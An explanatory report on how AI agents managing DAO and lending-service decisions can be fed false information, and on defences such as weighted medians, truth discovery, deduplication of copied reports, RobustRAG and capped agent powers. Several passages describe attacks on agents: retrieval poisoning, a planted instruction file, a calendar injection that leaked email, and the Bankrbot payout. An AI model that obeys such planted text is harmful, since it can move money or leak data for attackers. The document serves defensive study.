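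| Method | Result | Fewest feeds an attacker needs to control the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83.1 | 1 |
| Median | 100 | 4 |
| Weighted median with these weights | 40 | 2 |

The weighted median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as the false feeds hold less than half of the weight. The more the weight is concentrated in a few feeds, the fewer an attacker has to capture to reach half. If each feed's share of the weight is capped at c, the attacker needs at least 1/(2c) feeds, so a cap of 0.15 means capturing at least four.

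An attack that needs fewer feeds isn't always cheaper, though. Suppose that corrupting a light feed costs $10,000 and corrupting a heavy one costs $1 million. With equal weights, the attacker could take over four of the light feeds for $40,000. With the concentrated weights, all five light feeds have a combined weight of only 0.4, so the attacker needs at least one heavy feed and three light ones, at a cost of $1.03 million. Concentrating the weights can therefore be worthwhile if the heavy feeds are much harder to corrupt, but it is a mistake if their weights reflect only past accuracy.

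Even an unweighted median has drawbacks. It gives no protection when most of the feeds copy their price from the same exchange. It is also slow to reflect real price changes. If the token really had fallen to 40 and two fast feeds showed it first, the median would stay near 100 until two more caught up.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

An agent often has no trustworthy record to base its weights on. Truth discovery methods estimate the true values and the reliability of the sources at the same time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes their use in combining conflicting information from many sources.

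A simple version starts with equal weights and repeats two steps. It computes an estimate x̂ from the readings xᵢ and the weights wᵢ, then gives each source a new weight according to how close its reading was:

x̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = 1 / |xᵢ − x̂|

For the seven feeds above, the first estimate is the mean, 83.1. The honest feeds are closer to it than the false ones, so the method gives them more weight, and the next estimates are about 92, 97 and 99. The method has largely discounted the false feeds, although nobody identified them in advance. Practical systems judge each source over many questions, which provides much more evidence of its reliability than a single price does.

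This works when the honest sources agree with each other and the errors are scattered, but it fails if enough false sources agree. Suppose four false feeds report 40 and three honest ones report 99, 100 and 101. The estimate starts at 66, drops to 62 and then 58, and keeps falling towards 40. The method also rates the honest feeds as unreliable, and if it carries its weights forward, those feeds will count for less on the next question too. A group of false sources could therefore gain weight on minor questions before giving a false answer to an important one.

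One defence against colluding sources is to look for suspicious agreement between them. *SmartMTD* (Fang, 2017) models two kinds of relationship between sources to estimate their reliability and detect malicious agreement, and it allows a question to have several true answers. Honest sources also agree, because they describe the same world, so agreement on an unusual error is much better evidence of collusion than agreement on a fact. To use that evidence, however, a system must already know which claims are errors.

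### Sources that betray trust, and sources without a record

A reputation is a weight that a source earns over time. An attacker can earn a good one by reporting accurately for months, when a false report would gain little, and then lie once when a lot of money is at stake. A feed that sends 499 accurate reports and then a false one about a crash still has a record of 99.8%, the same as a feed that made one innocent mistake in 500 reports.

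Giving recent behaviour more weight limits how long a source can keep misleading the system after it turns dishonest. For example, a system might average a source's old score with its latest result, counting 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a false one. One false reading cuts a perfect score to 0.5, but three correct readings bring it back above 0.9. An honest source that makes a mistake loses just as much. No formula prevents the first deliberate false reading, because until then the attacker's record is identical to an honest source's.

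The risk of losing its reputation deters a source from lying only if the reputation is worth more to it than what it would gain from the lie. A data firm that depends on subscriptions has a lot to lose, but someone who built up a forum account for a single deception does not. Control of a source may also change, as it did when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account.

Newcomers cause the opposite problem, because a system that gives new accounts no weight will ignore their true reports too. But if a new account carries more weight than one with a bad record, anyone caught lying can open another, and a Sybil attacker can open hundreds. New accounts therefore have to start with little weight, which is unfair to honest newcomers. The agent can partly make up for this by checking the service's balances when it receives a low-weight report, even though the report can't trigger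 a pause on its own.

### Search systems that weight documents

An ordinary retriever ranks documents only by relevance, which is why a few planted texts did so well in the PoisonedRAG experiments. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for health information that multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source:

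score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(source type of d)

| Type of source | Weight λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36, while a government page with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 and ranks above it. To return k documents, the system first fetches 3k candidates, so that a reliable document just outside the top k can move up. An attacker who wanted to fill all five places in a search result would therefore do best to fill all 15 places in the candidate pool, since reranking can't promote a document the system never fetched.

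The paper presents these weights as assumptions about health sources and tests how much the results depend on them. The weights were not learned from data, and the paper does not claim they are the best possible. They would suit some other subjects badly. Health research changes slowly enough for journals and governments to keep up, but the first true report of a theft from a lending service would probably be a forum post. The order of the last two rows also rewards publishers for hiding that AI wrote a text, since doing so raises the text's weight from 0.30 to 0.35.

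Other systems learn the weights from experience. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025), each source has a reliability score that rises when its documents contribute to correct answers and falls when they contribute to errors, based on user feedback. Because the experiments showed that models sometimes answered without using the documents they had retrieved, the system also keeps a usefulness score for how much the model draws on each source. It uses the usefulness score to choose which sources to search and the reliability score to rank the results.

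Keeping the scores on a blockchain makes them hard to alter secretly, but it doesn't prevent dishonest feedback. An attacker with many user accounts might be able to raise the score of a false source or lower the score of a true one. Because the updates add up, a source with a long good record could also remain trusted after sending false data several times.

In both systems, software applies the weights before the model reads anything. This should be more reliable than telling a model which sources to prefer, given the earlier finding that two agreeing social media posts could reverse a model's preference for authoritative sources.

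### The UMA vote on the Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, UMA, an oracle that weights its voters by wealth, gave an answer that contradicted the known facts. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, uses UMA to settle its contracts. Anyone could propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond, and the outcome stood unless someone challenged it. Challenges are rare. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts them at about 1.5% of proposals, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found disputes in less than 1% of the markets settled through UMA.

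When there is a challenge, holders of UMA's token vote on the outcome, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter has staked, or locked up. On a yes-or-no question, this works like a weighted median because the answer with more than half of the weight wins. According to UMA, voters have 24 hours to commit a hidden vote and another 24 hours to reveal it.

The contract was a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April, with about $7 million at stake. Between 24 and 25 March, the market's odds of a "yes" rose from 9% to 100% (Malwa, 2025, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*). The contract paid out as "yes", although neither government had confirmed a deal. Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure"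 (Web3 Is Going Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

Critics accused a large token holder of forcing a false result to win a bet. Many reports repeated the claim that this person had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) attributes the figure to a user on X. Blockchain data supports a smaller figure. Cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identifies a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and was among the five largest stakers. Both figures could be right if the same person controlled the other accounts, but the reports don't establish that.

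Even 25% is far from a majority, so other holders must have voted "yes" too. UMA's rules may help explain why. After a vote, UMA takes tokens from people who voted with the minority or didn't vote and gives them to the majority, according to an audit by the security company OpenZeppelin (2022). This should reward correct votes, but UMA has no measure of correctness other than the vote. Fairy (2025), in *Polymarket suffers governance attack*, reports the critics' view that voters therefore follow the large holders. Votes are hidden at first, so a small holder would have to guess how the large ones will vote. As in truth discovery, honest dissenters lose influence over later questions.

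UMA's supporters replied that the oracle had worked as intended and nobody had attacked it. A user on X, quoted in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025), blamed negligence by both Polymarket and UMA. In this account, Polymarket did not announce that it was too early to settle the contract until everyone had committed their votes. The large holders then revealed their "yes" votes to avoid a penalty, although they could have withheld them and let the question go to another round.

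The sums involved give the defenders some support. The biggest winner made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000, while BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost more than $2 million. The owner had begun collecting them over a year earlier and is unlikely to have bought them just for this contract. Someone who already had the tokens could still have used them to rescue a losing bet, so the small winnings don't rule out manipulation. The oracle clearly answered too early, but the evidence for deliberate manipulation is weaker than many headlines suggested.

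UMA argues that its votes are secure because buying 51% of the tokens should cost more than an attacker could gain by corrupting a vote. This argument barely addresses holders who already own a large share, or a minority that others follow. During a later dispute, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that holders want honest results because the token would be worthless otherwise. This incentive is real, but a holder with a large bet on one contract might still gain more from a false result than they would lose on their tokens.

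Later evidence supports the concern about concentration. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most UMA disputes. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. Voting power was also concentrated at Compound, a blockchain lending service, where eight addresses controlled about half of the votes, according to research cited in Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*.

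UMA has since made it harder for a narrow majority to win. The proposal *Increase SPAT to 65%* raised from 50% to 65% the share of all staked tokens that must agree, and UMA's *DVM 2.0* now lists the higher figure. By the proposal's calculation, the change would have affected only 6 of 291 votes in 2025. The change also lets a smaller group obstruct a true result, because holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens can now force the question into another round.

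An agent that reads UMA's answers may give the oracle a single weight without accounting for the weights of the voters inside it, where ten wallets may decide the answer. A language model could judge disputes instead. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 past disputes using only information from before each decision. The models agreed with UMA's final answer in 71% to 90% of cases.

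Using a model might remove the conflict of interest, because a model has no bets. But agreement with UMA is a weak test of judgement, as agreement with the voters was for DAO-AI. The models also got their evidence from the web, so a trader who could no longer win by holding tokens might instead publish false reports for the models to find.

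## Cross-checking sources

False reports on the web are less dangerous to an agent that looks for confirmation before it acts. Cross-checking means acting on a claim only if separate evidence confirms it. The case for it is an argument about coincidence:

1. Several sources report the same thing.
2. If the report were false, they would probably not all have made the same mistake.
3. The report is therefore probably true.

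An agent can count the sources that agree, but it is much harder to know whether they could all have made the same mistake, because that depends on where each one got its information.

On 7 April 2025, a false report spread that President Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came from an X account with 800 followers. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a much larger account, Walter Bloomberg, repeated the claim, CNBC's analysts discussed it on air, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. The Walter Bloomberg post had cited Reuters. An agent that checked X, CNBC and Reuters would have found three sources in agreement, but their citations were circular.

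The market swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. Prices had started to rise shortly before the first posts, as PolitiFact notes, so they too would have seemed to confirm the report.

### What independence is worth

If each of n sources is wrong with probability e, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is eⁿ. For three sources with e = 0.1, that probability is 0.001, but it stays at 0.1 if all three copy the same upstream source.

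Many real sources fall between these extremes. Three price services may each make their own mistakes but take their prices from the same exchange. If someone compromises that exchange with probability c, and all three services then report the false price, the probability that all are wrong is

c + (1 − c)eⁿ

| Number of sources | Independent | All copies of one source | Own errors, plus a shared source compromised with probability 0.02 |
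|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

The joint error never falls below 0.02, however many services the agent adds. After the third service, the agent would do better to find one that uses a different exchange.

Even independent agreement may not make a claim probable if the claim was very unlikely to begin with. Suppose thefts happen on one day in 1,000, and each source correctly says whether there was a theft 90% of the time. If three independent sources all report a theft, the probability that one happened is

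(0.001 × 0.9³) / (0.001 × 0.9³ + 0.999 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.42

If two of the three merely copied the other, it is about 0.009.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had near-copies at other outlets. The true share is higher, because their sample left out many matching articles. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated content.

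The researchers then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. The models read false claims about invented people, so they had little besides the reports to judge the claims by.

| Model | Accepted after one report | After three copies | After three copies and a note that all came from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
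| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increases for the two Gemini models were too small to be statistically significant, and Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of the note explaining that the three reports were rewrites of one story. Even with the note, it accepted 36% of the claims when the reports had different wording. All four models are old or small, so current ones may do better.

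Software can remove copied reports before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims, keeping one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies and 14% when they were rewritten. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points, or by 10 points with Llama 3.2. But the test they used to find rewrites recognised only 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source, and nothing they tried detects outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

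*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that telling a model to discount copies can also make it give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. Medical reviewers are stricter. They link all the papers about one clinical trial and treat the trial as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that check medical claims give too much credit to several papers from one trial.

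### How many false sources a system can tolerate

A median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half of all the readings are false. Suppose f readings are false and there are at least 2f + 1 readings. For the median to be higher than every honest reading, at least f + 1 readings would have to be higher than every honest one, but only the f false readings can be. The same reasoning rules out a median lower than every honest reading.

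The classic result on Byzantine agreement sets a stricter limit. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who communicate by messenger and must agree on whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. Without signed messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

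Three agents cannot reliably cross-check orders if one of them is dishonest. Suppose a coordinator tells agent A to pause withdrawals, but agent B tells A that its own order was to carry on. Either B is lying or the coordinator sent them different orders, and A cannot tell which. A has to obey the coordinator in case it is honest. B has to do the same, so a dishonest coordinator can make one agent pause and the other carry on. With a fourth agent, the three that received orders can compare them and follow the majority.

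Taking a median is easier than getting the generals to agree because a single agent has all the readings. The generals must first agree on what the readings are, since a traitor may send each of them a different one. A single agent with seven feeds can therefore tolerate three false ones, while seven agents that must act together without signatures can tolerate only two dishonest members. Signatures prevent a traitor from forging another general's order. Lamport and colleagues show that loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are, provided they can tell when a message is missing.

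*Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chainlink, the largest blockchain oracle service, reports the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. The system uses 31 computers and allows for 10 dishonest ones. It collects at least 21 readings and publishes the median. The computers sign their readings, but fewer than a third of them can be dishonest because messages may arrive late.

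In practice, the median's guarantee can still allow substantial manipulation. Zhai and colleagues found that honest readings differed by up to 13.13% of the price. In simulations using past data, dishonest computers could shift the published price by up to 8.47% while keeping it within the range of honest readings.

### RobustRAG

An ordinary search system gives the model all its results together, so one false document can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers.

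For multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most votes wins. If nine honest documents give six votes to one answer and three to another, a tenth document cannot change the winner, whatever it contains. In general, k false documents cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than k votes among the honest ones. For short written answers, RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer using only the common keywords.

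When one document in ten was false, Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of the short-answer ones, even against an attacker who knew exactly how the system worked. When they ran actual attacks, at most 15% succeeded, compared with 37–100% without the defence. The system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary one. The models are now old, and the tests did not include questions that require combining facts from several documents.

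The guarantee holds only if honest documents containing the answer outnumber the false ones, so it disappeared when five of the ten documents were false. It would not have helped in the PoisonedRAG experiments, where planted texts could fill all five places. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) later tested a defence with the same design against a newer attack that used a single planted document. The attack succeeded 43%, 39% and 20% of the time on three question sets. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covered only a minority of short-answer questions.

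Later systems are designed to lose less information when they combine answers. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), checks the separate answers for contradictions and keeps the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. Its guarantee holds when up to a fifth of the documents are false if the contradiction detector makes few mistakes, or just under half if it makes none.

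In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate model, and remove the outliers. They too assume that fewer than half of the documents are false, and warn that false documents which support each other can exploit checks based on agreement. These systems count each document separately even when several share a source, so six articles based on one false press release could outvote four accurate ones. Removing copies first would help, but only with copies that software can recognise.

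### Checking the thing itself

The best way to confirm a report is often to check its original source rather than find another report. PolitiFact compared the tariff posts with the original interview and found that the posts greatly exaggerated Hassett's answer. An agent that read the interview would not have needed to work out which outlets had copied each other.

| Claim | Direct check | What the check could miss |
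|---|---|---|
| An official announced a policy | Read or watch the original statement | A forged or edited record |
| A code change only corrects spelling | Inspect the changed code | A flaw the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| A service has stopped working | Send it a test request | A fault that affects only some users |
| Someone has stolen deposits | Compare the balances on the blockchain with what they should be | A theft that has not yet begun |

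These checks are valuable because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the original report. The agent still has to choose a check that fits the claim. For example, a successful test withdrawal would show that withdrawals work, but not that all the deposits are there. The agent also has to look at the right part of the evidence. A reviewer who relies on the comments in a program's code is still relying on a description of what the code does.

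Sources can also be accurate without supporting the conclusion an agent draws from them. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents selected true posts about real news events. The posts suggested rumours that none of them established, and 12 of the 14 models tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Adding a program that checked whether any post directly supported the rumour raised the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

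### Are several AI models independent checkers?

An operator could ask models from several companies to check the same claim, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

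Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main test, the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families (φ) was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that level of correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, and its best member scored 71.8%. The questions were about how one sentence relates to another, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable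 readings.

The pattern also appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among their answers could have been right on those. That rate is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. It comes from only 17 problems, so it is uncertain, but it suggests that these correlations can understate how often models all fail together.

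These mistakes happened without an attack, and an attacker could make the models' errors even more alike by giving them all the same false text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents sharing a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number. In the rumour experiment, Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on the same posts and took a majority vote, but the majority still accepted the rumours more than half the time.

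A second model can still be useful if the operator doesn't rely on a majority. In the GitInject test with a false instruction file, two of the nine models reported the flaw. A majority vote would have approved the code, but a rule requiring direct inspection after any objection would have caught the flaw.

### Delay, cost and deliberate disagreement

Cross-checking takes time, and a thief may empty the lending service before a second source reports the theft. The delay is a serious objection to waiting for more reports, but a weaker one to direct checks, because an agent can read blockchain balances in seconds. Extra feeds and model calls also cost money, but an operator can spend less by cross-checking only claims that could trigger an important action.

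A rule that requires two sources will also reject true news that only one has reported so far. With its standard settings for short answers, for example, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least two of ten answers, so it discards a fact that only one document contains. When only one report exists, the agent should look for direct evidence and not treat the lack of a second as proof that the first is false.

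Attackers may also want to stop sources from agreeing. Someone robbing the lending service would benefit if one source kept reporting that all was well. The table shows how three rules would perform with three independent sources, each wrong 10% of the time, if an attacker then took control of one and made it report falsely in whichever direction did more harm.

| Reports needed before pausing | False alarm, no attacker | Missed theft, no attacker | False alarm, one source controlled | Missed theft, one source controlled |
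|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% | 19% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% | 100% |

Requiring all three sources to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker who controls one source block every pause. If only two of the three must agree, neither kind of attack succeeds every time, although an error rate of 19% is still high. Checking the balances directly would reduce it more than adding another source that repeats the same reports.

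Tests of a cross-checking system need to measure missed warnings as well as false alarms. An agent that never paused withdrawals would never be fooled by reports of invented thefts, but it would also fail to respond to real ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026) makes a similar point about search systems, which can lower the success rate of attacks by refusing to answer.

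## Limits on automatic action, and human review

An agent that cross-checks its sources will still be fooled sometimes, so its owner also has to limit the damage a wrong decision can do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests estimating the damage from an injection as the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

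By this test, Bankrbot was very dangerous, because it could send a large sum to anyone. A cap of $500 a day would have limited the loss to $500, whatever Grok posted. The lending service's agent is much safer because it can only pause withdrawals. If it could also lift a pause, an attacker might trick it into lifting one that was justified, so the DAO should leave lifting pauses to a person or a fixed program.

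### Six limits on the lending agent

| Limit | How the DAO could apply it | What it costs in a real theft |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the powers the job requires | The agent can pause withdrawals but not resume them, move deposits or edit code | The agent can't move deposits to safety |
| Cap | The agent slows withdrawals to 2% of deposits an hour instead of stopping them | The thief still takes up to 2% an hour |
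| Allowed recipients | If the DAO later lets the agent move deposits, a fixed program permits only the DAO's reserve account | The money has nowhere to go if the thief controls the reserve |
| Delay | The agent alerts the staff and waits ten minutes before pausing | The thief has ten more minutes |
| Reversible first step | The agent pauses withdrawals for 15 minutes, and only a person can extend the pause | The thief can continue afterwards if nobody responds |
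| Safe default | A fixed rule applies when the agent fails or nobody answers | The rule may be the wrong one for this emergency |

How long the agent should wait depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose that a person can find out for certain during the delay. Let p be the probability that the theft is real, L the amount a thief would take during the delay, and F the cost of a needless pause. Waiting costs p × L on average, and pausing at once costs (1 − p) × F, so pausing at once is cheaper when

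p > F / (F + L)

If a needless pause costs $20,000 and a thief would take $500,000 during the delay, the agent should pause whenever the probability of theft is above 3.8%. If a 15-minute pause costs only $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Short, reversible pauses therefore let the agent act on very weak evidence, as the DAO would want in a real theft.

The 0.2% threshold also suits an attacker who wants the pause itself, such as someone who has bet on the token's fall. The formula treats p as a fact about the world, but an attacker can create alarms at will, and at this threshold the alarms hardly need to be convincing. The DAO could limit the agent to three pauses a day, but the agent might then have none left when a real theft began. After the third pause, a person should decide whether to pause again.

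When withdrawals are paused and nobody answers the request for review, both resuming them and keeping them paused carry risks. If they resume automatically, a thief will prefer to strike while the staff are asleep. Keeping them paused means that a false alarm at night locks out every depositor until morning. A fixed program could do better by comparing the service's balances with its records and extending the pause only if they don't match.

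### Buterin's case against "naive AI governance"

The DAO would face a much larger risk if it let an agent hand out money. In September 2025, Vitalik Buterin called naive "AI governance" a bad idea. He predicted that if an AI allocated funding, people would plant jailbreaks, meaning text that gets a model to break its rules, "in as many places as they can" (quoted in Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*). He was responding to Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, who had shown that hostile text in a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT reveal a user's private email.

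Together with his replies and earlier essays, the post supports an argument like this:

1. An AI that allocates money has to read text written by people who want the money.
2. Some of them will try to manipulate it, and they can try many times.
3. Some attempts will succeed.
4. If one fixed model makes every decision, the same trick can work repeatedly, and outsiders have little incentive to find and correct the error.
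5. The loss may be large and sudden.
6. A DAO should therefore not give a single model control of its money.

Almost everyone would agree that applicants will try to manipulate whoever hands out grants, but whether they will keep succeeding is more disputed. Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, said jailbreaks were a temporary problem that developers would solve fairly quickly, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. Hostile commands have indeed become less effective against newer models.

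Buterin's argument also applies to manipulation without commands. In a follow-up quoted in AMBCrypto's *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin*, he said that jailbreaking "is not a binary" and compared milder manipulation to a fraudster wearing a suit to look trustworthy. An example would be a polished application that exaggerates a project's importance. Better resistance to commands would do little against it.

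Vitalik Buterin pointed out in a January 2024 essay that attackers can practise on their own copy of a decision-making model if it is public, but that an encrypted model takes a lot of computation to run. Cryptonary's *Vitalik writes on the promise and challenges of crypto AI* quotes his warning that if attackers could manipulate an AI oracle, a huge amount of money "could disappear in an instant". The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) reports that he was more optimistic about AI systems taking part in markets and other mechanisms that people had already designed.

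The premise about large losses is the weakest, because their size depends on the agent's powers. One person who replied to Buterin argued that blockchain programs could restrict what the AI can do, much as some wallets require several signatures, and let anyone audit its reasoning. This is a good answer for an agent that can only pause withdrawals. It works less well for grants, because a manipulator can still collect many small payments if only the size of each one is capped.

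### Info finance

Buterin's alternative is an open market of models, in which anyone can enter a model, anyone can trigger a spot check, and a human jury judges the result. This is a form of what he calls info finance, which means starting with a fact you want to know and designing a market that rewards people for revealing it. Buterin, in *From prediction markets to info finance*, credits the economist Robin Hanson with a version that works roughly like this:

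1. The DAO chooses a jury that its members trust but that is too slow and expensive to consult on every decision.
2. Traders, many of them AI models, bet on what the jury would decide.
3. The DAO normally acts on the market's prediction without calling the jury.
4. In a small share of cases, 0.01% in Buterin's illustration, the jury does decide, and the bets pay out according to its verdict.

Suppose hostile text causes one model to estimate that a project deserves 10% of the funding, when the jury would give it 2%. The model buys claims on the project at 10 cents each, and the traders who sell them gain 8 cents per claim when the jury rules. This profit gives people outside the DAO a reason to look for manipulation that they would not have if the DAO relied on one fixed model.

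If the jury checks few cases, traders might not bother to study the rest. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, offers a solution. If the jury will check 10 of 100 projects, a trader who puts in one dollar gets 100 claims, one for each project. Each claim pays 10 cents if the jury checks that project and nothing otherwise, so the full set always returns a dollar. The trader can use each claim to bet on its project's score. Since nobody knows which ten projects the jury will check, traders have to take care over all 100.

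Kannan also objected that nobody ever learns which project really was the best one to fund, so a market has no correct answer to predict. The jury's verdict fills this gap, but the market then inherits the jury's bias. If w is a project's true value and b the jury's expected bias, then

expected jury score = w + b

A trader who knows the bias will trade until the price reaches w + b. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities during trading so that nobody can predict their bias. Hiding identities wouldn't remove a bias that most experts share, such as a preference for famous projects.

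Deep Funding has already used this idea to pay for software that Ethereum depends on. A trial in late 2025 covered 45 code repositories. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers then used a market to divide $350,000 among 98 repositories and the software they rely on.

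In that round, each percentage point of market weight is worth $3,500. The organisers point out that a project that buys its own claims to raise its weight gives other traders a chance to profit. But the project may accept a trading loss if the extra funding is worth more. The model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades when the organisers published their update, so they might not push the price back. The organisers also supply money to keep the market liquid, which makes it harder for both manipulators and honest traders to move prices.

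The jury also has problems. *Deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 judgments by 51 jurors, who compared two projects at a time. They agreed 89% of the time on very different projects but only 63% of the time on similar ones. Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg) found that the typical juror called one project five times as valuable as another, while the best fit to all the judgments implied a ratio of 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, which helped give the higher-rated project roughly a quarter of the funding in the resulting calculation.

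Recruiting jurors was even harder. Niemerg opened a new version of the jury website to the public and Buterin publicized it, but only about 20 people completed the process. A committee of three decides which of their judgments count, so an attacker would only need to influence a few people.

Info finance looks promising for grants, where a DAO can wait months for a verdict. It can't replace the lending agent, because no jury could meet in time to stop a theft. A jury could still review the pauses afterwards and help the DAO adjust the agent's limits.

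### The case for automated governance

Supporters of automation can reply that Buterin compares AI with an attentive community that most DAOs don't have. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes low participation and concentrated token ownership as central problems for DAOs. In a DAO like Compound, an agent would mostly replace a few large holders, who may have interests of their own. The agent could read every proposal, apply the same criteria each time and leave a record for others to inspect.

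Speed is an even better argument for automatic action, because a vote usually takes days and a thief can empty a lending service in minutes. Balietti and colleagues note that quick decisions from the top often work better in a crisis than fragmented efforts, but they also warn about AI decisions that nobody can explain or answer for.

Buterin accepts much of this. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that he considers token voting inefficient and easy to capture, and suggests AI as a remedy for decision fatigue. He still objects to AI making the decisions. In a post quoted in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he writes that "AI becomes the government" is dystopian and "leads to slop when AI is weak".

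Low turnout is a good reason to want help from AI agents, but it does little to justify letting them control members' votes. If most members let similar agents vote for them, turnout will rise without adding much independent judgement, and one false report could sway all the agents at once. At Event Horizon, a majority of the agents could direct the entire pool of votes.

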